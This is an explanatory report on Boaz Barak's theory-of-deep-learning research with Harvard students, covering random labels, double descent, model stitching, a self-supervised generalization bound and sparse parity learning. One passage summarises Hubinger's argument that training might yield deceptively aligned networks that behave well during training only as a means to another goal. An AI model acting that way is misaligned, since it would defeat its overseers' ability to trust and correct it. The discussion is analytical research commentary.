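# Boaz Barak's research on the theory of deep learning with Harvard students

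## What the group set out to explain and what Barak counts as theory

Boaz Barak is a professor of computer science at Harvard University. From about 2019, Barak, several Harvard students and a few outside co-authors studied deep learning, the method behind most current artificial intelligence. They asked why large neural networks work on data they have not seen, and why some of the networks' abilities appear suddenly during training. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets from examples. By the late 2010s, these networks classified images about as well as people do, with far more weights than the standard theory of learning allowed for.

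Barak's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a 2004 thesis on cryptography at the Weizmann Institute, posts at Princeton and Microsoft Research, and many papers on computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires. He turned to machine learning later. In his November 2019 blog post *Puzzles of modern machine learning*, he wrote that he had only begun looking at the questions it discusses the year before. Since January 2024 he has also worked at OpenAI, where he has co-written papers on the safety of language models, and he teaches a Harvard course on AI safety.

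Five students appear repeatedly in the author lists. Barak advised Preetum Nakkiran jointly with Madhu Sudan, Yamini Bansal jointly with David Cox, and Gal Kaplun alone. Tristan Yang was an undergraduate. Benjamin Edelman, who finished a Harvard doctorate in 2024, wrote several papers with Barak but is not on Barak's list of advisees. Two of the best-known papers also had authors from outside Harvard. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI co-wrote "Deep Double Descent" (2019), about test error that falls, rises and falls again as networks grow. Surbhi Goel, who is now at the University of Pennsylvania, co-wrote "Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" (2022), about how networks learn a simple parity task.

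### Training, overfitting and the random-label experiment

Suppose an engineer wants a network to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. The engineer collects a training set of n labelled photographs and picks a loss function, which is large when the network's answers are wrong and small when they are right. The engineer then usually trains the network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD takes a small random batch of photographs, works out which way to change each weight to lower the loss on that batch, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats with another batch, many thousands of times.

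Training error is the share of training photographs that the network still gets wrong. The engineer cares more about test error, the share it gets wrong among new photographs from the same source. The generalization gap is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on new data. A network with a large gap has overfitted, meaning it has matched accidents of its training set that do not recur elsewhere. Statisticians traditionally describe the choice of model size as a trade-off between bias and variance. A model with too few parameters is too rigid to capture the real pattern (high bias). If it has too many, it fits the accidents of its sample so closely that another sample would have produced a quite different model (high variance). In this view, test error should fall and then rise as models grow, and the best number of parameters is below the number of examples.

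In *Puzzles of modern machine learning*, Barak traces the mathematics of this picture to the Chernoff bound. For a single classifier fixed in advance, the probability that its error on n random examples differs from its true error by more than ε is roughly exp(−ε²n). Training chooses among many classifiers, so one has to add up this probability over all of them, and the total stays small only if there are fewer than about 2^(ε²n). The number of classifiers grows roughly exponentially with the number of weights, so the guarantee covers models with fewer weights than examples but not larger ones. With 50,000 examples and a tolerance of five percentage points, ε²n is 125, but networks trained on that many images routinely have more than a million weights.

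*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) used a simple experiment to show that a better way of counting was unlikely to bring the effective number of parameters down enough. Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, which left no relation between images and labels to learn. They then trained ordinary networks on the result without changing any settings. A version of the Inception network with 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training set and 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, and no special measures against overfitting, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test set. Fitting the random labels took longer only by a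 small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels.

So the same architecture and algorithm, with the same perfect training score, can produce a gap of 14 points or one of 90. Fitting the training data is therefore not enough to guarantee anything about new data. The result also rules out several more refined explanations. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is, is defined by how well the class can fit random labels. For these networks it is close to its maximum of 1, so a bound based on it gives no useful guarantee. Uniform stability measures how much the trained model can change when one example changes. It ignores how the labels are distributed, so it cannot distinguish the run that generalizes from the one that doesn't. The usual remedies for overfitting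 don't account for the difference either. When Zhang and colleagues switched off both random cropping of the images and the penalty on large weights, Inception's test accuracy fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%.

The experiment does not rule out bounds that include a term measured on the actual data. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak later proved such a bound for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns mostly from unlabelled examples.

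Barak illustrates the problem with a network that is large enough to fit 20n arbitrary labels and is given n real training examples. Some setting of its weights gets all n right and 19n other examples wrong, so it has zero training error but does worse than a coin toss on new data. Many such settings exist, but SGD does not find them. An explanation of generalization therefore has to involve SGD and the kind of data people actually use, as well as the loss. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from the observation that these networks generalize well despite lacking a simple model class.

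### Three gaps and five kinds of result

In January 2021 Barak opened a Harvard seminar on the theory of machine learning with a post called *ML Theory with bad drawings*. He described it as a stream of consciousness, and it is loose in places, but in it he sets out fairly precisely what he would accept as theory. He starts with a system that interacts with the world and some notion of whether the interaction succeeds. Ideally one would build the most successful system possible, but in practice three gaps separate that system from the one training produces.

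The model gap exists because engineers search only a restricted family of systems. Some restriction is unavoidable because most functions that sort 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes are too complicated for any realistic computer to evaluate. People's ability to do a task suggests that some circuit of reasonable size can do it too, but the chosen family may not contain such a circuit.

The metric gap is the difference between what people want and what they can measure. A self-driving car succeeds if it brings its passengers to their destination safely, quickly and comfortably. Its designers might optimise accuracy on a set of recorded street images, which is at best correlated with that success. Barak thinks this gap is perhaps the widest.

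The algorithm gap arises because a neural network's loss is not convex. It has no single valley that every downhill path leads to, so where SGD ends up depends on where it started and how it moved. Barak's network with the 19n sabotaged examples is an extreme case. It is perfect by the training metric, and only the route SGD takes keeps engineers from ending up with it.

Barak sorts the results of theoretical computer science into five kinds, most of them with joking names. The best kind is end-to-end analysis. An example is the analysis of quicksort, a common method of sorting a list. Theorists can work out the distribution of its running time down to the constant, and the algorithm they analyse is the one programmers run. He considers this kind of analysis unachievable almost everywhere else.

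Barak illustrates the next two kinds of result with linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The simplex algorithm usually solves such problems quickly but takes exponential time on certain inputs. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan gave an algorithm that provably runs in polynomial time, but the polynomial is so large that nobody would use it. Barak calls this a "proof of concept", a guarantee for an impractical method. It mattered because it encouraged the search for better methods. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar found the interior-point method, which is practical, although the versions people run still differ from the one with the proof. A "character witness" result proves something good about an algorithm people do use, but less than they would like. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed, using an approach called smoothed analysis, that simplex runs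 in polynomial time on slightly perturbed inputs, so its bad cases are in a sense unusual. Barak puts generalization bounds that are better than trivial, but too weak for practical use, in the same category. He hopes that algorithms with better bounds will at least perform better.

A toy problem keeps the feature under study and drops the rest. Barak uses two examples to show that choosing one is harder than it looks. Networks whose width tends to infinity do not learn their own internal features in that limit, even though they seem close to real practice, where bigger is usually better. Deep linear networks seem pointless because a chain of linear functions is just another linear function, but they are the better model for studying how the training algorithm selects among solutions, because gradient descent on a two-layer linear network favours solutions of low rank, roughly those that combine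 few independent patterns.

The last kind is "theory without theorems", and the example is the random-label experiment. Barak defends counting it as theory because it "ruled out in one fell swoop a whole direction" for proving bounds. The result applies to every bound of a certain form, including those nobody has written down yet, whereas a benchmark score describes only one system. People normally look to theorems for that kind of generality. The argument is convincing for refutations, where one good counterexample is enough. It is weaker for positive regularities, since a pattern found in a dozen networks may not hold in others.

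His students worked in both of the less orthodox categories. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Nakkiran's 2021 thesis as "Towards an Empirical Theory of Deep Learning". Edelman's 2024 dissertation, *Combinatorial Tasks as Model Systems of Deep Learning*, is based entirely on toy problems. The wider field has moved in a similar direction. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is already emerging, and by theory they mean an account of the important properties and statistics of training. Their coauthor Blake Bordelon took Barak's 2021 seminar.

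### Are all successful networks alike?

The metric gap raises a practical worry about what happens to everything engineers did not measure when they push hard on a measurable proxy. Barak describes two possibilities. Under Goodhart's law, the system does very well on the proxy and badly otherwise, as when an accurate image classifier fails on slightly altered pictures. Under what he calls the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, all successful systems resemble one another, so success on one measure brings success on related ones. For example, classifiers trained on ImageNet have proved useful for very different images. Barak admits that nobody can predict well which possibility will hold. His impression in 2021 was that networks follow the Anna Karenina principle in their representations (the internal features they compute from an input) and Goodhart's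 law in their decisions.

Five months later he and two of his students published a test of the half about representations, *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021). They used a technique that Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi had introduced in 2015. They joined the first ℓ layers of a trained network, B, to the layers after the ℓ-th in another trained network, A, using one small new layer. They trained only the new layer and kept the other weights frozen. In their image networks, this layer could recombine the features at each position in the image but could not use features from neighbouring positions. The "stitching penalty" is the test error of the combined network minus that of A. A low penalty means that A's upper layers can use B's features after a simple transformation.

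To check that the joining layer wasn't doing the learning itself, Bansal and colleagues stitched the bottom of an untrained, random network to the top of a trained one. The penalty was high, particularly when they replaced many layers.

Trained networks behaved differently. Pairs that shared an architecture but started from different random weights could be joined at any layer with at most about 3 percentage points of extra error on CIFAR-10. Networks that had learned their features from unlabelled ImageNet images could be joined to conventionally trained ones with at most about 5 points. Even a network that had learned only to tell animals from objects, or had trained with half its labels randomised, had a first half as good as a standard network's. The authors also found that layers from a better network can improve a weaker one, as when the lower layers of a network trained on 25,000 images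 improved one trained on 10,000. They conjectured that for "natural" architectures and data, any two networks from independent runs of the same training procedure will stitch together at every layer with little loss. They did not prove this, and the conjecture depends heavily on what counts as "natural". All their experiments used images, and most joined networks of the same architecture.

It is harder to say what a low penalty means. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that late layers of one small network could feed much earlier layers of another with high accuracy, which is odd if the joining layer is matching similar representations. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network on plain patches of colour and another to recognise handwritten digits whatever the background colour. On images where each digit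 had its own background colour, the two networks stitched together did better than the digit network alone, although the colour network had never seen a digit. They could also stitch in clusters of random noise in place of the first network.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this last experiment trains the joining layer on a different task from the original one, but the colour experiment stays within the 2021 set-up and is enough to support their criticism. The random-network control does not rule out that criticism, because colour features, unlike random ones, do sort the images into the right classes. Bansal and colleagues had written that networks with very different internal representations would fail to stitch, and this now looks wrong. Their results show that the parts of separately trained networks are interchangeable for a given task, which is a real and somewhat surprising regularity,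 but not that the parts encode the same information. A 2026 paper, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accepts the criticism and attributes the problem to the method's failure to account for which changes in the input each network ignores.

Other researchers have pursued the Anna Karenina idea without stitching. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones had more similar representations. They also reported that better language models match vision models more closely in which items they represent as similar, and proposed that all of these models are converging on one statistical model of reality. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, then showed that common similarity scores rise with the width and depth of the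 networks even when the representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by recomputing each score after shuffling which input went with which. Most of the convergence on global measures disappeared. Agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours, the kind of measure Huh and colleagues had used in their main experiments, remained after the correction, but agreement about how far apart those neighbours lie did not.

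## Experiments on standard networks: double descent and a measured bound

In their best-known experiments, Barak and his students measured how test error changes as a network grows, trains for longer or gets more data. They built on *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), in which Belkin, Hsu and colleagues proposed that the textbook U-shaped curve is only the first part of a longer one. As a model gains parameters, its test error falls, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, where the model can barely fit all its training examples, and then falls again. Belkin and his co-authors named this shape double descent and found it in decision trees, random-feature models and small two-layer networks.

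The group had itself proposed that longer training also adds complexity. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on two-class tasks, such as telling the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. At each stage of training, they measured how much of the network's performance could be explained by a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values. Early in training, the linear classifier explained most of the performance. When the network matched the linear classifier's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 task, the share was 80%, compared with 31% for an artificial classifier that was just as accurate but made its mistakes at random. The network later learned things no linear classifier can express, but it kept the linear part even after fitting every training image. They conjectured that SGD learns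 simple functions first and more complex ones later, but they had no measure of complexity that would make this precise.

### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, replaced the parameter count with a quantity that depends on the training as well. For a training procedure T and a small tolerance ε, the effective model complexity (EMC) is

EMC(T) = max { n : E[Error_S(T(S))] ≤ ε }

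Here S is a random set of n labelled examples, T(S) is the network that the training procedure T produces from them, and Error_S is that network's error on S. EMC is the largest number of training examples on which T reaches, on average, close to zero training error. T includes the architecture, the optimiser and the number of steps, so longer training can raise EMC without adding weights. Wrong labels lower EMC because they are harder to fit. Rademacher complexity depends on neither the true labels nor the training procedure, so it cannot predict where the peak will be.

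The interpolation threshold is the point where EMC equals n. The authors' hypothesis has three parts:

- If EMC is sufficiently smaller than n, any change that raises EMC lowers test error.
- If EMC is sufficiently larger than n, any change that raises EMC also lowers test error.
- If EMC is about equal to n, raising it may make test error better or worse.

Random-feature models are the easiest case to check. They are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so training changes only the d weights of the second layer. Each training example then gives one linear equation in d unknowns. A model with 1,000 features can generally satisfy at most 1,000 such equations, so its EMC is 1,000. Nakkiran and his co-authors tested such a model on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and test error peaked near 1,000 examples. Adding examples made the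 model worse as the training set grew toward that size.

### Size, time and data

The main experiment on model size used ResNet18, a standard image network, in versions from very narrow up to the usual width. Each version trained for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set) on CIFAR-10, with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. As the networks widened, test error fell, rose to a peak at the threshold where a network was just wide enough to fit the training set, and then fell again. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the peak appeared even without added label noise. On CIFAR-10 without noise, the ResNets' test error only levelled off near the threshold.

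The peak moved with the threshold, which is better evidence of a link between them than any single curve. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images makes them harder to fit, and it shifted both the threshold and the peak towards larger networks. Adding label noise or more examples had the same effect.

To study the effect of training time, the authors trained ResNet18s of different sizes on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. In large networks, test error fell, rose as training error approached zero, and then fell again. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the data by the end of training, test error followed the classical U-shaped curve, so stopping early gave the best results. The smallest networks kept improving throughout. In some runs with 10% noise, the final error was lower than the first minimum, so stopping at the first rise would have given a worse network. But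 the paper's summary of results lists no case of this second fall over time without added label noise.

The third finding is that more training data can make a network perform worse. The researchers trained Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to translate German into English using either 4,000 or 18,000 sentences. The larger set generally lowered test loss, but it also moved the peak in test loss towards larger networks, because fitting more sentences takes a larger network. Some networks of intermediate size were near the new peak and did worse with 18,000 sentences than with 4,000.

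In the blog version of *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues pointed out that theorists cannot hope to prove, in general, that SGD works at least as well when the network is slightly wider or when it has one more training example, because neither claim is always true. Like the random-label experiment, this result contributes to theory without proving a theorem.

### Why error peaks at the threshold

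A model with two weights can show the mechanism. Suppose both true weights are 1, and the two training examples give the equations w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₁ + 1.01w₂ = 2.01, whose only solution is the correct one. If noise changes the second label to 2.06, the only solution becomes w₁ = −4 and w₂ = 6, which fits both examples but predicts badly on most others. Adding an irrelevant third feature, equal to 1 on the first example and −1 on the second, allows infinitely many settings to fit the noisy labels. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is about w₁ = 1.01, w₂ = 1.02 and w₃ = −0.02. The third weight fits most of the noise, and the other two stay close to their true values.

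At the threshold, roughly one solution fits the training data, and noise distorts that solution. Many solutions fit beyond it, and training can find a good one. Several groups proved in 2019 that linear models behave this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, cautions that the cleanest of these results concerns one simple kind of data and one estimator, and so isolates a single mechanism.

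For deep networks, the explanation is a conjecture, though one experiment supports it. Combining five networks' predictions by vote improved accuracy most near the threshold, as one would expect if each network there had fitted the noise differently. But OpenAI acknowledged in its summary of the paper that SGD finds the good solutions "for reasons we don't yet understand".

Even a linear model can fail to fit the noise closely beyond the threshold. In the blog version, the authors fitted a polynomial of degree 1,000 to noisy points from a cubic curve, and the result stayed close to the cubic. A reader pointed out that this depended on how the authors had scaled the polynomial's terms, which made gradient descent favour low degrees. When the authors rescaled the terms, the curve went through the noisy points in narrow spikes. They agreed that the scaling mattered, but noted that the spiky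 curve still matched the cubic better than a polynomial of degree 20 did.

### How well the hypothesis holds up

The hypothesis is imprecise, as its authors say. They set the tolerance ε at 0.1 by rule of thumb and do not define "sufficiently" smaller or larger. The width of the critical region varies with the data and the training procedure in ways they could not predict. The hypothesis allows any outcome inside that region, so only a rise in test error well away from the threshold would contradict it, and nobody yet knows how far away that must be.

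Critics can also object that label noise greatly strengthens the effect. The authors reply that noise stands in for a mismatch between the task and what the network can easily represent. They imagine labels that follow a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn. A perfect classifier could predict these labels, but they would be as hard for the network to fit as random ones and would produce the same peak. The peaks found without added noise on CIFAR-100 and in translation support this reply. It explains less well why the second fall in test error during training never appeared without added noise.

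A more practical problem is that engineers often stop training early, once error on held-out data stops improving, and this removes most of the peaks. The authors answer that a network stopped early never reaches zero training error, so its EMC stays below n and their hypothesis predicts no peak. That is consistent, but it also means that ordinary good practice mostly avoids the effect. The one exception they found was ResNets on CIFAR-100 without label noise, where the peak remained even with optimal early stopping. They found no case in which more data hurt when early stopping was optimal.

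Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this requires new theory. He traces double descent back to at least 1989 and explains it with a bound that is decades old. Before seeing the data, one gives each possible classifier h a weight P(h), with larger weights for simpler classifiers. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every h is at most its training error plus

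√( (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n )

This is the counting argument that Barak traced to the Chernoff bound, except that the bound now depends on how simple the chosen classifier is, which engineers can estimate from the size of the network's compressed file. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that guarantees at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights. Past the threshold, larger networks can fit the data equally well and compress to smaller files, so the bound can fall along with the test error in the second descent.

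Wilson is right that the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity, and EMC starts from the same point. But his bound takes the trained network as given. He calls it a "fascinating open question" why larger networks end up more compressible, which is close to the question the 2019 paper left open. His suggested answer is that good solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than bad ones do. In one experiment he cites, researchers drew weights at random until they hit a setting with low training loss, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones. If this holds widely, less of the generalization is due to SGD itself.

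Evan Hubinger, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), drew a more worrying conclusion. In *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, Hubinger (2019) noted that beyond the threshold many networks score perfectly on the training data, so the biases of the training process determine which one it produces. He took the second descent as strong evidence that these biases favour simplicity. He worried that training might therefore produce a network that searches for ways to reach some goal (mesa-optimization), since such a network may be a simple way to get good behaviour. The network's goal might match the intended one only on the training data (pseudo-alignment), or the network might behave well in training only as a means to some other end (deceptive alignment).

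Double descent is good evidence that the choice among equally good fits matters, but that is only the first step of this argument. It provides no evidence that the simplest fit contains a goal, and the polynomial example shows that what counts as simple can depend on something as incidental as scaling. Hubinger thought the most important open question was which of these fits training favors.

### Do language models reach the threshold?

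The networks in these experiments see the same examples many times, whereas large language models have mostly read each passage once. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani, Barak and colleagues (2023) studied this single-pass case. They pointed out that every batch is new, so training and test data have the same distribution and there is no generalization gap to explain. They compared small and large batches on image networks and a small version of the language model GPT-2. With repeated data, small and therefore noisier batches eventually gave better networks, but in a single pass, large batches did better at every step. The randomness of SGD saved computation in the single-pass case but did not lead to better solutions.

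In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues made it possible to estimate how far language models are from the threshold. They trained small models on random strings, which can only be memorised, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. When they used real text, test loss rose as the information in the training set approached this capacity and fell quickly once the information exceeded it. So language models can show double descent, roughly where the 2019 hypothesis predicts. But one 2024 model they mention has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), about 7 terabytes of data. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. Even if the text compresses tenfold, that is still about 200 times more data than the model can store. This fits the observation in *Not All Explanations for Deep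 Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale.

That may change as fresh text runs short. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, expect data to soon replace computing power as the main limit. They trained language models repeatedly on sets of 10 to 100 million tokens. Loss on new text fell to a minimum after about 9 to 14 passes, then rose with no second descent, while training loss kept falling. Larger models reached this minimum in fewer passes. Averaging several models' outputs reduced the rise, much as voting helped near the threshold in 2019.

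Repeating training data a few times does little harm. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as useful as fresh text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports that larger datasets can be repeated more times without much harm.

The 2019 results are more likely to matter in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small specialised set, than in a single pass over the web. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model with 7 billion weights learned more from many passes over a few worked solutions than from one pass over a larger set. Its gains levelled off only as it approached full memorization, although by standard metrics it was overfitting.

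### A bound for networks that learn without labels

EMC locates the peak in test error but does not measure the generalization gap. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*, derived a bound on the gap for one kind of training. A network first learns a representation from unlabelled images, for example by giving similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. The engineer then freezes the network and fits a simple, usually linear, classifier to the features and labels. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, these classifiers fitted only 15 to 25% of the training set, while ordinary networks fit all of it.

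A classifier that cannot fit noise can still have a large gap. The paper describes a representation that is excellent on the training images and outputs zeros for every other image. A simple classifier on top of it cannot fit noise, but it fails on new images.

To account for such cases, they train the classifier a second time after replacing a small share η of the labels, usually 5%, with random ones. They score all answers against the original labels and define three gaps:

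- The robustness gap is the accuracy on the training set after clean training minus the accuracy on it after noisy training.
- The memorization gap is the accuracy on the whole training set after noisy training minus the accuracy on just the examples that received wrong labels.
- The rationality gap is the accuracy on those wrongly labelled examples minus the accuracy on new examples after clean training.

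When the three gaps are added, the middle terms cancel and leave training accuracy minus test accuracy, which is the generalization gap. In *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak count any negative gap as zero, so the sum can exceed the generalization gap but never fall below it. They name the third gap for the intuition that training on a dog labeled "cat" should not make a classifier more likely to recognise that dog than if it had never seen the dog.

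Only the memorization gap has a proven general bound. It is at most (1/η)·√(C/2n), where C measures the complexity of the simple classifier and is no larger than the length of its description. The size of the representation does not affect the bound, because the network learned it without labels, so it contains no information about which labels are wrong. The simple classifier can treat the mislabeled examples differently only by storing information about the noise, and a small classifier can store little of it.

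The authors measured the other two gaps on standard networks. The table gives some of their results in percentage points. They used data augmentation for the ImageNet row but not for the CIFAR-10 rows.

| Method and network | Data | Test accuracy | Generalization gap | Robustness | Rationality | Memorization | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 92.00 | 1.97 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 15.75 |
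| AMDIM, own encoder | CIFAR-10 | 87.38 | 6.68 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 5.69 | 70.52 |
| AMDIM, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 66.28 | 14.73 | 1.81 | 0.00 | 16.63 | 100.00 |
| SimCLRv2, ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 77.24 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 47.90 |

The measured gaps add up to roughly the true generalization gap, but the proved bound is much looser, and in the third row it guarantees nothing. The bound's better values also depend on measurement. With η at 5% and 50,000 images, the bound is below 100 points only if C is below 250. Description length would make C too large, because a linear classifier that sorts 2,048 features into ten classes has over 20,000 weights. The authors instead estimated from repeated runs how much the classifier's mistakes reveal about the noise, which gives a far smaller C.

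The rationality gap is a more serious limit because its definition includes test accuracy, so anyone who can measure it can already compute the generalization gap. The result is therefore a guarantee only if we assume that the rationality gap is small. The paper defends this assumption with a second theorem, which shows that if a procedure has a positive rationality gap, another procedure does better on new data by about that amount. The better procedure is impractical, though, because it has to retrain the classifier for every new image. On ImageNet with augmented images, the rationality gap was as large as 5.46 points.

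The bound on memorization also does not apply to ordinary supervised networks. They fit the wrong labels along with the right ones, so their memorization gap is close to its maximum. The bound does not cover methods that keep adjusting the representation once the labels are available, such as fine-tuning, either. Bansal and her co-authors suggest that ordinary networks may in effect learn a representation first and a classifier second, so a similar argument might apply to them, but they describe the evidence for this as very preliminary.

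## A toy problem with proofs: how networks learn parities

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) uses a toy problem, sparse parity, to study step by step how SGD gets from random weights to a network that generalizes. Neither double descent nor the bound for self-supervised learning explains this process. In sparse parity, each input is a string of n random bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden set of k of those bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. The network sees labelled inputs and has to discover which k bits matter. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a light bulb wired to k of n switches, where flipping any one of the k turns the bulb on or off.

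Suppose the hidden set is bits 3, 8 and 21, and a learner guesses bits 3, 8 and 22. The guess gives the right label exactly when bits 21 and 22 are equal, which happens half the time. So a learner with two of the three bits right scores no better than one with none right, and it cannot improve its guess one bit at a time.

With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets, and each noiseless example rules out about half of the wrong ones. After 15 examples, fewer than one wrong set survives on average, and after 25 a survivor is very unlikely. So a small amount of data is enough to identify the correct set, but finding it is computationally difficult. If every label is correct, a program can treat each example as a linear equation modulo 2 and solve about 50 of them together. But a few wrong labels ruin that method, and ordinary gradient training does not work that way.

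The statistical query (SQ) lower bound makes the difficulty precise. An SQ algorithm receives only averages over the data, such as how often bit 7 matches the label, and each average may be off by up to τ. Gradient descent on large batches is close to this, since every component of the gradient is an average. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so one query can have a correlation above τ with at most about 1/τ² of them. Zero is an acceptable answer for all the other parities, so an answer of zero rules out only about 1/τ² candidate sets of bits. With τ fixed, getting through all the sets takes on the order of n^k queries, or 125,000 for n = 50 and k = 3. This is why theorists usually put the number of gradient steps on the order of n^k, although each step makes one query per weight, so a larger network can need somewhat fewer steps.

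### Hidden progress or lucky guesses

Barak and colleagues trained 15 network configurations, from single neurons to Transformers, on parities with n between 10 and 30 and k between 2 and 4. Each training step used a new batch of 1 to 1,024 examples. In each setting, at least 5 of 25 trials found the hidden bits within 100,000 steps. The error usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly, though they also found set-ups with no plateau. Training time grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, not far from the SQ limit. This is better than one might expect, because nothing in most of these networks favours functions of only a few bits.

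Trying sets at random would also take about n^k attempts, and its error curve would look the same, flat until the lucky guess and zero afterwards. But three results suggested that SGD was doing something else. A random search is as likely to succeed at step 10 as at any later step, so a few runs should have finished almost at once, and none did. Runs that started from the same initial weights but used different examples took similar times, so the initial weights mattered much more than which examples were drawn. And random search should be about ten times as fast in a network with ten times as many neurons, but extra width helped much less.

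### One neuron, five bits

The alternative is easiest to see in a case small enough to compute by hand. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the label y is the product of the hidden bits. In this example n = 5 and k = 2, and the hidden bits are bits 1 and 2. The network to be trained is a single ReLU neuron, which outputs the sum w₁x₁ + … + w₅x₅ if it is positive and zero otherwise. All five weights start at 1, and the loss is minus the label times the output.

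The gradient on weight i is the average of −y·xᵢ over all 32 inputs, where inputs that leave the neuron off count as zero. The neuron is on for the 16 inputs that have more +1s than −1s. For bit 1, y·x₁ equals x₁x₂x₁, which is x₂. Among the 16 inputs, x₂ is +1 in 11 and −1 in 5, so the gradient is −(11 − 5)/32 = −0.1875, and bit 2 has the same gradient by symmetry. For bit 3, y·x₃ equals x₁x₂x₃, which is +1 in 7 of the 16 inputs and −1 in 9. The gradient is therefore −(7 − 9)/32 = +0.0625, and it is the same for bits 4 and 5.

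Gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient. After one step of size 1, the two hidden weights are at 1.1875 and the other three are at 0.9375, so anyone who reads the weights can already tell which bits matter. But the neuron is still on for the same 16 inputs, so a measure of error based on its decisions would show no progress.

The same calculation works for larger n and k. The signal on a hidden bit depends on how strongly the neuron's on-off pattern correlates with a product of k − 1 bits, because multiplying the label by a hidden bit cancels that bit. The signal on an irrelevant bit depends on the correlation with a product of k + 1 bits. Mathematicians call these correlations Fourier coefficients, and *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* names the difference in size between the two signals the Fourier gap. When all the weights start equal and k is even, the hidden bits' signal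 shrinks with n like n^(−(k−1)/2), and the other signal is smaller again by a factor of roughly n. (When k is odd, the signals from equal weights cancel to zero, so the proofs that start from such weights cover only even k.)

For n = 100 and k = 4, the larger signal is on the order of one thousandth. An average over B examples has a sampling error of about 1/√B, so a single batch needs roughly a million examples for the signal to stand out. With smaller batches, each step is mostly noise, but the signal keeps the same direction while much of the noise cancels, so over many steps the hidden weights should grow larger than the rest. Wrong labels do little damage. If a share η of the labels is wrong, the average signal is multiplied by 1 − 2η and keeps its direction.

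This predicts that something in the weights should grow during the plateau. Barak and his coauthors tracked how far the weights had moved from their starting values and found that this distance rose steadily while the error stayed flat. They call such a quantity a progress measure. Together with the evidence on timing, the steady rise is strong evidence against random search, because a learner that was guessing would make no progress until it guessed correctly.

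### The two theorems

The first main theorem in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* shows that a fairly ordinary two-layer ReLU network, trained in an unusual way, learns any parity with even k. The first-layer weights start at +1 or −1, the batches contain on the order of n^k examples, and the first layer trains for a single step before the second layer starts training. The network's width depends on k but not on n. The proof uses the Fourier gap directly. With such a large batch, one step reveals the hidden bits, and the second layer then only has to combine useful features.

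That result proves that gradient training can find the hidden set, but it does not describe the experiments. For n = 30 and k = 4, n^k is 810,000, while the largest batch in the experiments was 1,024. The result also does not explain the plateau, because in the proof the first layer makes all of its normally slow progress in one very large step.

To study the plateau, the authors analyzed an idealized network. It divides the n bits into k blocks, each containing one hidden bit, computes a weighted sum for each block, and multiplies the k sums together. They proved that the network's error stays at 49% or higher for nearly all of training, and that the network learns with batches of any size.

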